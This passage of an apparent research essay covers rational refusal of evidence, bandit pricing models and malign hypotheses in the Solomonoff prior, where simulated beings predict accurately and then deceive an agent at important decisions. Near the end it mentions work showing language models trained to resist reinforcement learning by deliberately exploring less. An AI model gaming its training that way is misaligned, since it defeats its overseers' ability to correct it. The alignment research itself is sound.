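| 10 | 0.89 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.56 | 0.03 |
| All | 0.44 | 0.02 |

An agent that stands to lose ten rounds should try B if B would be a large improvement, unless the agent is almost sure that B is bad. If the improvement would be small, even a recoverable loss can be a good reason to refuse.

A harmless side test can help even if the main test is fatal. The agent will take B once the odds of ruin fall below (u − v)/v, which is 0.8 for u = 0.9 and 0.02 for u = 0.51. It starts at odds of 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5. For u = 0.9, a reassuring result must therefore be about 1.9 times as probable if B is safe as if B is ruinous, which many side tests could achieve. For u = 0.51, it must be 75 times as probable, which few could achieve.

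Physicists used a side test of this kind when some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN, might create black holes or other objects that would destroy the Earth. Cosmic rays have long collided with the Earth and other bodies at higher energies than the collider's. CERN's safety report, quoted in Physics World, estimated that the universe had already produced the collider's planned total of collisions about 10³¹ times.

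Even that many repetitions don't help if both hypotheses predict the same result. Physics World explains that the Earth's survival might not prove the collider safe, because black holes made by cosmic rays would pass through the planet at high speed, while those made in the collider could linger. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano therefore refined the argument by considering white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop fast black holes and yet still exist. Their argument worked because the feared hypothesis made a prediction about something other than the collider. No such argument is possible with a dogmatic prior, because its threatening hypothesis makes the same predictions as the ordinary mixture about everything the agent can see while it obeys.

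An agent with a shorter horizon has less future to lose, but also less time to benefit from a better course. If B yields 0.9 or 0 from the first round onwards, these effects cancel and the threshold is 0.44 for every discount factor. The horizon matters when the good and bad results arrive at different times. If B yields 0.9 for ten rounds before any ruin begins, the threshold is 0.49 for γ = 0.99, while an agent with γ = 0.9 takes B even if it is certain of ruin. With a recoverable loss of ten rounds, impatience has the opposite effect. Reducing γ from 0.99 to 0.9 lowers the threshold from 0.89 to 0.55, because the loss comes first.

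Being able to use a test's result many times favours testing only if a bad result would leave later choices to use it on. Suppose 100 identical robots each follow course A, and one of them can try B while the others wait. If B is ruinous, only that robot is lost. If B is safe, all 100 can switch. With u = 0.51 and w = 0.6, a lone robot should refuse the test, but a group of more than 75 should run it. Having more rounds ahead does not help a lone robot in this way, because ruin would end them all. But if a bad trial would lose it only one round, it is in the same position as the group. A seller who can change a price every week therefore has more reason to experiment than one who sets it once.

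### Refusing evidence that costs nothing

Some philosophers deny that a rational agent must always accept free evidence. One argument uses Newcomb's problem, in which an agent can take either a closed box alone or both that box and a second one containing $1,000. A predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both. Skyrms supposes that the agent may look inside the closed box before choosing, and that the predictions are just as accurate for people who look. Evidential decision theory values an action by how good the news of it would be. Followers of this theory refuse to look, because they expect that they would then take both boxes whatever they saw, which would be a sign that the closed box is empty. Causal decision theorists reply that looking cannot change what is already in the box.

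A different argument starts from the philosopher Lara Buchak's view that a rational agent may give extra weight to bad outcomes. One can calculate expected utility by starting with the utility of the worst outcome, then adding each possible improvement multiplied by the probability of getting at least that much. Buchak's theory first applies a function r to these probabilities. With r(x) = x², for example, an improvement with a probability of 0.5 is multiplied by only 0.25.

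*Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* (Campbell-Moore and Salow 2019) shows how such an agent comes to refuse free evidence. The agent holds one of 100 lottery tickets and must choose between a sure $1,000 and a gamble that pays nothing for ticket 1, $2,000 for tickets 2 to 11 and $1,000 for the rest. If utility equals money and r(x) = x², the gamble is worth 0.99² × 1,000 + 0.1² × 1,000 = 990.1, so the agent prefers the sure $1,000.

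Now someone offers to tell the agent whether its ticket is among the first 11. If it is, the gamble becomes worth (10/11)² × $2,000, or about $1,653, and the agent will switch to it. If it is not, both options pay $1,000. Accepting the information therefore amounts to choosing the gamble, which the agent currently considers worse, so it would pay up to $9.90 not to be told.

The same thing can happen with a feared action. Suppose the agent with r(x) = x² is considering B, with u = 0.9. Without further information, it refuses B when (1 − w)²u < v, which lowers the threshold for w from 0.44 to 0.25. Now suppose it is offered the free alarm described above, without the coin toss that made it noisier. If the alarm stays silent, the agent will take B, which it then values at 0.64. But there is a 6% chance that the alarm stays silent and B is ruinous. Before listening, the agent therefore values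 the plan of listening and then choosing at 0.94² × 0.5 + 0.32² × 0.4, or about 0.483. Since A is worth 0.5, it prefers not to hear the alarm. An expected-utility maximiser with the same beliefs would gain 0.098 from hearing it.

Buchak's explanation is that evidence can mislead by making it reasonable to take an action that turns out worse. For an expected-utility maximiser, the benefits of gathering evidence always outweigh this risk, but for a more cautious agent they may not. According to an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture handout, Buchak uses this to argue that acting on faith without seeking more evidence can be rational if one is already confident and any contrary evidence would be sparse or unreliable.

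Critics can take the refusal as a reason to reject the theory. Richard Pettigrew and Rachael Briggs argue that only expected-utility maximisers are rational, while Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, maintains that their arguments fail. Another option is to keep the agent's caution but change how it plans. If the lottery agent decided beforehand to take the sure $1,000 whatever it heard, and kept to that decision, listening would do no harm. Campbell-Moore and Salow accept that this restores the rule, though "somewhat trivially". The agent must also be able to stick to a plan that it will no longer prefer.

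Buchak has also suggested that an agent who avoids evidence might serve its goals and still fail as an inquirer. Campbell-Moore and Salow object that if the agent may be cautious about money, it may be equally cautious about the accuracy of its beliefs, and then avoiding evidence can sometimes be right for the sake of accuracy too. They leave open whether this counts against caution or in favour of avoiding evidence.

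Imprecise probabilities cause a similar problem. Bradley and Steele consider an agent that knows ten black and ten white marbles are split between two urns, ten marbles in each, but has no idea how the colours are divided. A coin again picks the urn. The probability of black is exactly 0.5, so the bet that wins 3 or loses 1 is worth 1. If the agent learns which urn the coin picked, its probability for black spreads to the whole range from 0 to 1, and the value of the bet spreads to the range from −1 to 3.

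Under the gamma-maximin rule, an agent chooses the option with the highest minimum expected value. It takes the bet if it doesn't know the urn and declines if it does. Learning the urn therefore reduces its expected result from 1 to 0, so it would give up any amount less than 1 to stay ignorant. The agent also refuses a test that may be fatal if any weight on ruin that it considers possible is above the threshold. With v = 0.5 and u = 0.9, an agent whose weights range from 0.01 to 0.5 would refuse.

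Bradley and Steele recommend a more permissive rule, which excludes an option only if another is better under every probability the agent considers possible. They prove that this rule always allows the agent to accept free evidence. It sometimes also allows the agent to pay to avoid the evidence, but never requires that. This result is weaker than Good's theorem, though they argue that no plausible rule for imprecise probabilities does better. When the test may be fatal, the rule allows the agent with weights from 0.01 to 0.5 either to take B or to stay with A.

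### Whether refusal is a mistake

For an agent with precise probabilities that maximises expected utility, refusing a test is correct given its belief whenever its probability of ruin is above the threshold. Suppose a thousand agents each assign a probability of 0.6 to ruin from B, and B is in fact ruinous for 600 of them. They average 0.36 if they all take B and 0.5 if they all stay with A. An outsider who knows that B is safe for a particular agent can see that it loses 0.4 in every round by staying with A, but the agent has made no error in reasoning from its belief.

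Any mistake is in the weight. Bayes' rule does not determine what the initial weight should be, and the agent's later experience with A won't correct it. Still, the agent has some reason to distrust fears of this kind more than other beliefs. An agent that is too optimistic about an untried action tends to take it and find out, if it survives, whereas one that is too pessimistic keeps its belief. Unjustified fears are therefore likely to be more common than unjustified hopes among beliefs that go untested for a long time.

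An expected-utility maximiser cannot justify ignoring an indirect test that has no downside and might change its choice. The diner may be right not to risk a meal across the road, but could ask the people coming out how they feel with almost no effort.

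## A seller who rationally stops experimenting

In *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, Rothschild (1974) showed that a seller who reasons perfectly may settle on the worse of two prices forever. This can happen even though none of the seller's hypotheses predicts a disaster. A shop that tries a high price on one customer risks only that sale, and it can return to its usual price for the next.

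Rothschild's seller repeatedly chooses between two prices without knowing the chance of a sale at either. It discounts future income and plans optimally, accounting for what it would learn from each sale or refusal, so it experiments. *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers* (Loginova and Taylor, 2006) explains that the seller may stop before learning everything because experiments cost income.

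### Two refusals

Loginova and Taylor simplify the problem by assuming that every customer accepts the low price, so the seller is uncertain only about whether customers will accept the high one. Let the low price be 0.6 and the high price 1, and let p be the unknown probability that a customer accepts the high price. The seller should charge 1 if p is above 0.6. At first it considers every value of p from 0 to 1 equally likely, so it expects to earn 0.5 by charging 1.

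Loginova and Taylor's version has only two customers, and their formula implies that the seller should try the high price on the first one only if the low price is below about 0.56. At 0.6, the seller should not experiment. A seller with an endless line of customers has more use for the information. We can calculate how much more with the Gittins index, which John Gittins and David Jones introduced in 1974.

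The index of an uncertain option is the highest guaranteed payment per round that an agent would give up to try it. Villar, Bowden and Wason (2015), in *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials*, define it as

G = max over τ of E[r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(τ−1) r_(τ−1)] / E[1 + γ + … + γ^(τ−1)],

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the option's rewards and τ is the round in which the agent gives up on it. The agent may use any rule for giving up that depends only on the results so far.

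One such rule is to charge 1 until the first refusal. If all values of p are equally likely, the first n customers all accept with probability 1/(n + 1). For γ = 0.99, the discounted number of customers served averages 4.65 and the discounted number of sales averages 3.69, a ratio of 0.79. Rules that tolerate some refusals do better, and the best of them gives an index of 0.87.

Gittins and Jones proved that always choosing the option with the highest index is optimal, provided an option doesn't change while the agent isn't choosing it. The low price has an index of 0.6. Villar and colleagues give the index of the high price for γ = 0.99, and *Gittens Index* (2019) reproduces Gittins's figures for γ = 0.75.

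| Refusals so far, with no sale | Expected income from charging 1 | Index for γ = 0.99 | Index for γ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.47 | |

Suppose γ is 0.99 and the first customer refuses. The index is still above 0.6, so the seller charges 1 again, although it expects to earn only 0.33 from this customer. If the second customer also refuses, the index falls to 0.57, and the seller stops experimenting and charges 0.6 from then on. Every later customer accepts, but the seller doesn't learn whether they would have paid 1, so the index stays at 0.57.

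After the two refusals, the seller still believes there is a 0.4³, or 6.4%, chance that the high price is better, and this never changes either. Its belief is well calibrated. If many sellers faced values of p spread evenly between 0 and 1, a third of them would start with two refusals, and the high price would in fact be better for 6.4% of that third.

If p is actually 0.8, a seller that stops experimenting loses a quarter of its possible income from every later customer. The probability that the first two customers both refuse is 4%. The seller also stops after one sale and three refusals, or two sales and four refusals. Counting all such sequences, it ends up at the wrong price about 6% of the time.

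The opposite error, charging 1 when p is below 0.6, can't last, because the seller keeps learning about p and the index eventually falls below 0.6.

In Rothschild's full model, the seller is uncertain about the income from both prices, but the same thing can happen. If sales at the better price are poor by chance, its index falls and stays low once the seller abandons that price. The index of the other price approaches that price's true average income, and if it remains higher throughout, the seller never goes back. Two sellers with identical customers can therefore settle permanently on different prices. *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation* (Brezzi and Lai, 2000) showed that discounting leads to incomplete learning in a much wider class of bandit problems.

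### What more patience does

A less patient seller makes this error more often. With γ = 0.75, it gives up after an initial refusal, or after one sale followed by one refusal. If p is 0.8, it abandons the better price at least 38% of the time.

A limited number of customers has a similar effect. Villar and colleagues also calculate indices for an agent that doesn't discount but has a fixed number of rounds left. After one refusal, the index of the high price is 0.68 with 80 customers left, 0.62 with 40 and 0.33 with one. The seller would keep experimenting with 80 or 40 customers left, but would stop with one.

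No fixed discount factor below 1 removes the error completely. After n refusals and no sales, the probability that p is above 0.6 is 0.4^(n+1). Charging 1 once more costs the seller an expected 0.6 − 1/(n + 2) on the next customer. In return it could gain at most 0.4 on each later customer, and only if p is above 0.6. After discounting, all the later customers together count as γ/(1 − γ) customers. The expected gain is therefore at most

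0.4 × 0.4^(n+1) × γ/(1 − γ).

As n grows, this limit shrinks towards zero and the cost rises towards 0.6, so the seller must eventually stop. With γ = 0.99, four refusals in a row are certainly enough, since the gain is then at most 0.41 and the cost is 0.43. Calculating the index shows that two are enough. With γ = 0.9999, nine are enough. If p is 0.8, the probability of nine refusals in a row is about one in two million.

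*A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices* (2019) describes the same effect for options with normally distributed rewards. As γ approaches 1, the index approaches a quantile of the agent's beliefs about the option's average reward, and γ determines which quantile. Very patient agents therefore judge an option by an optimistic estimate of its value, but at any fixed γ they disregard some even better possibilities.

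The seller could avoid the error at almost no cost by its own standards. If it follows the index but also charges every thousandth customer 1, whatever has happened before, it eventually learns p. With γ = 0.99, these extra trials cost less than 0.00003 in present value, while selling at 0.6 forever is worth 60. *Optimal Learning with Endogenous Data* (Easley and Kiefer, 1989) proves a general result that fits this example. An agent can always come as close to the optimum as it likes with a policy that learns every parameter the data could reveal, although other policies just as close to the optimum may behave very differently in the long run.

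So discounted value is a poor guide to whether an agent will eventually learn the truth. Someone who cares about customers in the distant future as much as today's would judge the seller by its average regret, the income it loses per customer compared with always charging the better price. Villar and colleagues point out that the seller must never entirely stop trying either price if this average is to shrink to zero whatever the true probabilities are.

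### When the seller can choose any price

In the two-price model, each experiment has a substantial cost. A seller that can charge any price could instead vary it slightly and learn a little from each customer, but this may not be enough to learn the truth. Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, studied this kind of choice in general and found that, under broad conditions, the agent's beliefs always settle down, but not always on the truth. An agent following the optimal policy learns everything in some problems but not in others.

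In 1991, Philippe Aghion, Patrick Bolton, Christopher Harris and Bruno Jullien looked for conditions that guarantee adequate learning. According to Loginova and Taylor, they needed strong conditions even when demand has no randomness. Profit had to change continuously with price and be quasi-concave, meaning it rises to a single peak and then falls. With two peaks, a seller on the lower one could find that every small price change reduces its profit, and so see no sign of a better price further away.

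Andrew McLennan found in 1984 that learning can fail even with a smooth, single-peaked profit function. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010) study the same kind of seller in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*. The seller can charge any price x from 0.5 to 1.5 and knows that the chance of a sale is one of two functions of x.

| | Chance of a sale at price x | Best price | Income per customer at the best price | Income per customer at a price of 1 |
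|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep demand | 1.4 − 0.9x | 0.78 | 0.544 | 0.5 |
| Flat demand | 0.8 − 0.3x | 1.33 | 0.533 | 0.5 |

At a price of 1, both functions give a 0.5 chance of a sale, so neither a sale nor a refusal is evidence for one over the other. Harrison and colleagues call such a price uninformative. They first consider a myopic seller, which charges the price that maximises its expected income from the next customer. Companies often use similar methods, re-estimating demand after each sale and choosing the best price for the new estimate.

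Suppose the seller initially assigns a probability of 0.5 to flat demand. It charges 0.917, at which the chance of a sale is 0.575 if demand is steep and 0.525 if it is flat. A sale lowers its probability of flat demand to 0.477, and a refusal raises it to 0.528. After a refusal, it charges 0.929, where the two chances are slightly closer together, so the next result is weaker evidence. If its probability of flat demand were exactly 2/3, it would charge 1 and never learn anything more.

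Harrison and colleagues proved that, with straight demand curves like these, the seller's belief can never jump over 2/3. A seller that starts at 0.5 must therefore end up either at 0, having correctly identified steep demand, or at 2/3. A Bayesian agent's present belief equals the average of the beliefs it expects to hold later, so the final belief must average 0.5, which requires it to be 2/3 with probability 0.75. The seller is certain to get stuck at 2/3 if demand is flat and does so half the time if demand is steep.

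A stuck seller loses 6% of its possible income if demand is flat and 8% if it is steep. In simulations by Harrison and colleagues, the myopic seller's average loss after 500 customers equaled the ideal income from about 27 customers, and the loss kept growing in proportion to the number of customers served.

*Some People Never Learn, Rationally* (Loertscher and McLennan, 2020) shows why beliefs can drift towards such a point even with more than two hypotheses. Near the point, the agent's experiments are small, so its beliefs move in small steps. Suppose each new result is equally likely to multiply the distance from the point by 0.5 or by 1.5. The average multiplier is 1, but one result of each kind reduces the distance to 0.75 of what it was, so over many steps the distance shrinks towards zero. In general, beliefs can get stuck at the point if the expected logarithm of the multiplier is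 negative for every direction of approach.

Uninformative prices do not always prevent learning. Harrison and colleagues give another example, with curved demand functions, in which the myopic price jumps from 0.87 to 3.12 as the seller's belief changes. The uninformative price, 0.95, lies inside this gap, so the seller never charges it and quickly learns the truth. Loertscher and McLennan add that uninformative actions usually exist only by coincidence if the agent can observe more than two outcomes. For a seller choosing one price under two hypotheses, the hypotheses must agree on one probability if there are two outcomes, but on two probabilities at the same price if there are three.

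An important exception arises when a law has long fixed the price. Experience will then have eliminated every hypothesis that makes wrong predictions about that price. The remaining hypotheses agree about it, so by the time the seller is free to change the price, the seller would learn almost nothing more from keeping it the same.

Customers can also make a price uninformative on purpose. In Loginova and Taylor's main model, the seller faces the same buyer twice, and the buyer may refuse a high price the first time to avoid revealing how much they would pay. The seller then often prefers a price from which it learns nothing.

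### How far ahead the seller must look

The myopic seller ignores the value of information. McLennan proved that even an optimal seller, which takes that value into account, can stop learning before it finds the best price if it discounts the future heavily enough. Loertscher and McLennan extended this result to problems with any finite number of hypotheses.

A sufficiently patient seller will experiment. Suppose its probability of flat demand is 2/3 and it charges one customer 0.5 instead of 1. The lower price costs it 0.125 in expected income. A sale would lower the probability to 0.58 and a refusal would raise it to 0.93. Even if the seller never learned anything more, choosing the best price for its new belief would raise its expected income from each later customer by about 0.0057. With γ = 0.99, this gain is worth 0.56, over four times the cost. With γ = 0.9, it is worth only 0.05,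 so a single such experiment isn't worth its cost.

Enough patience fully solves the problem here because the seller's doubt never shrinks below a certain size. At a belief of 2/3, the gain from learning the truth is always the same, and a patient enough seller will pay to learn it. In the two-price model, further refusals can make the chance of any gain arbitrarily small, so some run of bad luck will stop even a very patient seller from experimenting.

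Harrison and colleagues offer two simpler repairs for the myopic seller. In the first, the seller avoids all prices close to the uninformative one. In the second, it prices as before, except that it charges a chosen experimental price whenever its belief comes close to 2/3. With either repair, the two demand functions always give noticeably different chances of a sale at the price charged, so the seller's doubt shrinks exponentially on average and its total loss stays below a fixed limit however many customers arrive.

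In simulations with the demand functions above, banning prices within 0.2 of the uninformative one limited the average loss to about seven customers' worth of ideal income. Charging an experimental price of 0.5 whenever the belief was within 0.3 of 2/3 reduced the loss to about four customers' worth over 2,000 customers. A badly chosen experimental price left the seller worse off than not using one. When it was 1, the uninformative price, the seller lost between 113 and 144 customers' worth.

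Both repairs require the seller to know which prices would be uninformative. This is easy with two possible demand functions and harder with many. Harrison and colleagues see no obvious way to extend the ban on certain prices to the harder case, but they suggest generalising the other repair by having the seller experiment whenever learning slows down.

### Impatience, an uninformative action and a feared disaster

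An agent that repeats one action and learns nothing about the alternatives may have stopped for any of three reasons.

| Why the agent stopped | Effect of more patience | Cost of one more trial |
|---|---|---|
| Impatience, as with the two prices | Errors become rarer but remain possible | At most one sale |
| An uninformative action, as with the two demand functions | Enough patience prevents the error | Part of the income from one sale |
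| A feared disaster, as with a dogmatic prior | Often no help, and sometimes a stronger deterrent | Possibly all future reward |

The three cases, which may look the same to an outsider, differ in what happens if someone forces the agent to make one trial. If the seller who stopped after two refusals has to try the high price a third time and p is 0.8, the customer will probably buy. That sale raises the index from 0.57 to 0.67, and the seller voluntarily starts experimenting again.

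One trial helps the myopic seller stuck at a price of 1 much less. If someone makes it charge 0.5 once, its belief moves away from 2/3, but the seller's own probabilities imply a 70% chance that the belief will drift back and the seller will get stuck again, so it needs a standing rule like those of Harrison and colleagues.

Forcing an agent to depart from its usual policy once also frees it from a dogmatic prior, but if the disaster it fears is real, the agent then has nothing left to gain.

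## A hypothesis with little weight that forbids its own test

The dogmatic prior keeps an agent from trying other actions by giving a weight of about 90% to the hypothesis that they lead to disaster. A much smaller weight can have the same effect when the agent has little to gain. An agent that is 97% sure of the truth may never take a slightly better action because it gives the remaining 3% to the hypothesis that this action leads to disaster.

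Suppose action A gives a reward of 0.50 in every round. Under the true hypothesis, which has a weight of 0.97, action B gives 0.51. A second hypothesis, with the other 0.03, makes the same predictions about A but predicts that taking B once will bring a reward of 0 in that round and every later one. The agent values B at 0.97 × 0.51 = 0.4947, so it takes A. By the threshold formula for a fatal test, any weight on the second hypothesis above 1 − 0.50/0.51, or about 2%, would have been enough to make the agent choose A.

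The second hypothesis is malign in the sense that it accurately predicts the results of the actions the agent takes, while its other predictions lead the agent to choose worse actions. Both hypotheses assign probability 1 to every reward the agent gets from A, so their weights stay at 0.97 and 0.03, and the agent keeps taking A. Its regret, the total reward it loses compared with always taking B, grows by 0.01 per round without limit, reaching 10,000 after a million rounds.

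The same weights do almost no harm to a predictor that watches somebody else take B. It initially puts a probability of 0.03 on a reward of 0. When the reward turns out to be 0.51, the malign hypothesis is refuted and the predictor makes no further errors. A theorem in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* limits the total expected log loss of this kind of mixture to at most ln(1/0.97), or about 0.03. The predictor reaches this limit exactly with its loss on the first reward. The agent predicts even more accurately, since it is never wrong about anything it sees, but it gets less reward than it could in every round because it never tests its prediction about B.

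The agent loses only 2% of what it could earn. If it discounts the future, its value is 0.50 instead of 0.51. The total loss still grows without limit over the rounds, which matters to someone who cares about distant rounds as much as the present one.

The hypotheses also have to agree exactly about A. Suppose a light flashes in half of all rounds, and the malign hypothesis puts the probability of a flash at 0.51. The flashes would push that hypothesis's weight below 2% after about 2,200 rounds on average, and the agent would then try B.

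### How a false prediction can escape testing

A hypothesis is a rule for assigning probabilities. Its predictions influence the agent's actions only through the agent's expected payoffs, but some patterns of prediction lead the agent away from the evidence that would refute them. We can derive three such patterns from the odds rule and the threshold formula.

In the simplest case, the malign hypothesis predicts disaster for indirect tests as well as for B itself. Suppose a gauge would show whether B is safe. An agent that could read it without risk would do so and then take B. But if the hypothesis predicts that reading the gauge is fatal too, then reading it and taking B is worth 0.97 × 0.51 = 0.4947, the same as before, and the agent doesn't read it. A weight of 0.03 can keep the agent from reading any number of gauges, because all of them together could bring it only the same extra 0.01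 per round. A commenter on Cole Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025) mentions a similar possibility, in which a hypothesis makes "false predictions about counterfactuals that are unlikely to be chosen".

An agent may also run many experiments and still learn nothing about B, if the malign hypothesis predicts all their results correctly. Suppose the agent starts with a weight of 0.582 on the true hypothesis, 0.018 on the malign one and 0.40 on a third, which also predicts that B yields 0.51. The agent values B at 0.5008, so the malign hypothesis has too little weight to deter it. It can then run an experiment, with no loss of reward, that will either confirm or refute the third hypothesis. It should do so, because B is certainly safe if the third hypothesis is right, and this possibility raises the agent's expected reward to 0.504. The experiment refutes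 the third hypothesis. Because the true and malign hypotheses predicted this result equally well, they divide the third's weight in proportion to their own. Their weights rise to 0.97 and 0.03, and the agent now refuses B.

The third pattern requires a family of hypotheses that predict disaster at different times. Suppose there are ten, each with a weight of 0.003. The first predicts that the first use of B brings ruin, the second that the second use does, and so on. An agent with γ = 0.99 refuses B, much as it did when a single hypothesis had the full weight of 0.03. If an operator makes it take B once and nothing bad happens, that refutes only one of the ten. The other nine still have a combined weight of 0.027, so the agent goes back to A. The operator has to force four trials before the remaining weight falls to 0.018 and the agent continues with B voluntarily.

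A commenter on Jessica Taylor's *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* (2017) describes a version of this problem for predictors. Someone designing a malign hypothesis would presumably make it differ from the truth only at late times, so even a long period of passive observation would not expose it.

If something kept forcing the agent to try B, even an infinite family would eventually stop deterring the agent. The weights of all its members add up to 0.03, so the total weight of those not yet refuted must eventually fall below any threshold. The exception is a family whose predicted losses grow. If each member has half the weight of the one before but predicts twice the loss, the next trial always looks equally dangerous, no matter how many the agent has survived.

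### What limits the damage

A malign hypothesis is easier to refute when it predicts ruin from more actions. Suppose it predicts ruin after any departure from A, and a new action C becomes available with a reward of 0.52 if ruin doesn't follow. The agent values C at 0.97 × 0.52 = 0.5044, which is enough for it to choose C over A. It survives, which refutes the hypothesis and removes its reason to avoid B as well. Taking C would not have refuted a hypothesis that predicted ruin from B alone. The broader hypothesis can therefore keep the agent at A only while every action it covers offers a small enough gain.

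The malign hypothesis must also predict everything on the agent's path as well as the truth does. A copy of the truth with an added punishment can do this. Leike pairs every environment on the agent's list with a twin that punishes any departure from the chosen policy, and uses a prior that favours the twins. Under a simplicity prior, a twin would normally get less weight than the original, because the policy and the punishment add bits to its program.

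A ratio of 0.03 to 0.97 corresponds to about five extra bits of description, enough to pick one item from a list of 32. Most threats would take far more bits to describe. The following figures are for an agent whose current policy yields a reward of 0.50.

| Extra bits in the twin's program | Weight relative to the truth | Largest gain per round it can block | Rounds until the loss adds up to 1 |
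|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1/32 | 0.016 | 64 |
| 10 | about 1/1,000 | 0.0005 | about 2,000 |
| 20 | about 1/1,000,000 | 0.0000005 | about 2 million |
| 30 | about 1/1,000,000,000 | 0.0000000005 | about 2 billion |

A single twin with 20 extra bits still makes regret grow without limit, but so slowly that the agent takes two million rounds to lose what it earns in two. The malign hypotheses would need far more weight than this, individually or together, to do serious harm.

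These figures depend on rewards staying between 0 and 1. Another commenter on Wyeth's post describes an agent whose world model suddenly predicts a utility of minus ten billion for most available actions. With a loss that large, a weight of about one in a trillion is enough to stop the agent from pursuing a gain of 0.01.

### Why a simplicity prior might favour such hypotheses

The table assumes that the program for a malign hypothesis has to spell out the threat. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that much shorter programs could produce hypotheses with the same effect. His argument concerns the Solomonoff prior, which gives shorter programs more weight and ignores how long they take to run.

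Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, considers the shortest program that predicts what a particular person will type next. The program could simulate the person and the room around them. It could also simulate the whole universe from the beginning and then pick out the person. That would take vastly longer to run but might need less code, since the universe may have started in a simpler state than the room is in now. Or it could simulate a different, even simpler universe whose inhabitants are simulating ours.

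Short programs are often roundabout, like the last option. For example, Xu imagines a version of Python in which the programmer must type every letter ten times, except inside quotation marks. The shortest way to write almost any long program in this language is to put ordinary Python inside quotation marks and add one command that runs it.

If the other universe contains intelligent beings with goals, they may realise that their actions affect the predictions of anyone who uses the Solomonoff prior. They could then simulate our world accurately for a long time, so that the program containing them keeps its weight, and alter the simulation when someone here relies on its predictions for an important decision.

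Xu estimates that the code for an extra universe would take perhaps 16 bytes, and considers anything from 10 to 1,000 plausible. The estimate starts from Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules and can produce very complicated patterns. Programmers have written it in as little as 6 bytes, and the rest of the code would set a starting pattern and a rule for reading off the output. The observations that identify an important decision in our world contain at least a million bytes, so every program that predicts them must be long, and the code for an extra universe would add very little.

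The simulators can also concentrate on the cases that matter to them. Xu guesses that only one universe in a million to one in a billion uses a version of the prior in which the simulators' universe is simple, and that only one decision in a thousand is important. If the simulators ignore all other cases, they can put a billion to a trillion times as much weight on the ones that matter. That would make up for about 30 to 40 extra bits, enough to offset even the last row of the table above.

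This explains why a disaster would follow one action and not another. In a discussion under *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy imagines someone who becomes convinced that simulators will send their family to heaven if they commit a murder and to hell if they don't. As with a dogmatic prior, the person's past observations fit this belief as well as they fit the ordinary one.

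### Programs and the beings they simulate

Xu considers the objection that a program which predicts correctly for a million steps and then turns malign should have less weight than one that keeps predicting correctly, because the first program needs an instruction to switch and so must be longer.

The answer depends on distinguishing a hypothesis from the beings it may contain. The hypothesis is a program that computes a universe and reads off an output. Beings who evolve in the simulated universe come up with the plan to predict well first and interfere later. The program has no line about deceiving anyone, so the plan adds nothing to its length. The tactics described above are literally tactics only when such beings exist. When a hypothesis is just a copy of the truth with a punishment added, it is protected from testing by coincidence or because someone chose a strange prior.

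A real learner can also limit its own exploration on purpose. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, showed that language models can be trained to resist reinforcement learning by exploring less. Such a model avoids successful actions to influence how training changes it. The Bayesian agent in the example, by contrast, avoids B only because it expects B to earn less.

### What the prediction guarantees cover

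John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, points out in a review under *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* that the argument seems to conflict with the error bounds for Solomonoff's method. Given enough data, the method predicts at least as well as any computable program in any computable world. Beings inside the prior can influence a prediction only by making it less accurate. Each time they do, the hypothesis containing them loses weight, so in the long run they should have no influence.

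The bounds limit the number of errors but not their timing. If the truth has a weight of one in a million, the predictor can guess wrong up to 19 times, and those could be the 19 times that matter most. Two commenters on Wyeth's post argued about this. One was reassured that similar bounds hold even for a predictor that considers only programs of limited length and running time. The other replied that a hypothesis containing goals could wait as long as necessary before making its one false prediction, and said they might pay $400 for a post explaining how the bounds rule this out.

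Wentworth accepts that the guarantees fail when the world depends on the predictor's outputs. Solomonoff's method is not computable, so a world that reacts to its predictions may not be computable either, in which case none of the method's hypotheses is true. Wentworth's example is AIXI, whose future observations depend on its present actions. Wentworth concludes that malign hypotheses are dangerous only in certain environments.

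This is slightly overstated for AIXI. If the environment's response to each action is computable, the environment is on AIXI's list, and the error bound still holds, though only for the actions AIXI takes. The true environment is missing from the list when it contains something as powerful as AIXI, such as a second copy.

Solving one of these problems does not solve the other. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* constructs a list of hypotheses that includes worlds containing agents of this kind, so the truth is on the list again. It also proves that for any environment and any deterministic policy, there are beliefs that make the policy look best and that experience under the policy never contradicts. So even agents with the truth on their list may stay with a bad policy. Most of the debate is about a separate question, how much weight a simplicity prior gives to such beliefs.

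### How much weight the simulators could have

In the example, the malign hypothesis had a weight of 0.03. Christiano's argument, if it works, could reverse the weights. With 0.97 on the malign hypothesis, the agent would value B at only 0.03 and refuse it, even if B gave the highest possible reward of 1.

Kosoy thinks that malign hypotheses could be "astronomically" more likely than the true one, and that the problem extends beyond the Solomonoff prior. It should affect any agent that prefers simple explanations, is clever enough to reason about possible simulators, and states its hypotheses in terms of its own observations. The last condition matters because a hypothesis about the laws of physics does not specify whose observations to predict, so it needs additional code to locate the observer in the universe.

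This point persuaded Wyeth, who had previously argued that if a good method of inference gives simulators serious weight, then so should we, and nobody is under attack. Solomonoff's method does not assume that it runs on a computer inside the world it predicts. Before any data arrive, its observations could just as well come from inside a star or a dust cloud. An ordinary hypothesis therefore needs extra bits to specify that they come from a machine that makes decisions. A hypothesis with simulators avoids most of those extra bits, since simulators would only want to influence observers that make decisions. Wyeth considers this advantage unjustified because we know that any machine making predictions about our universe is part of it.

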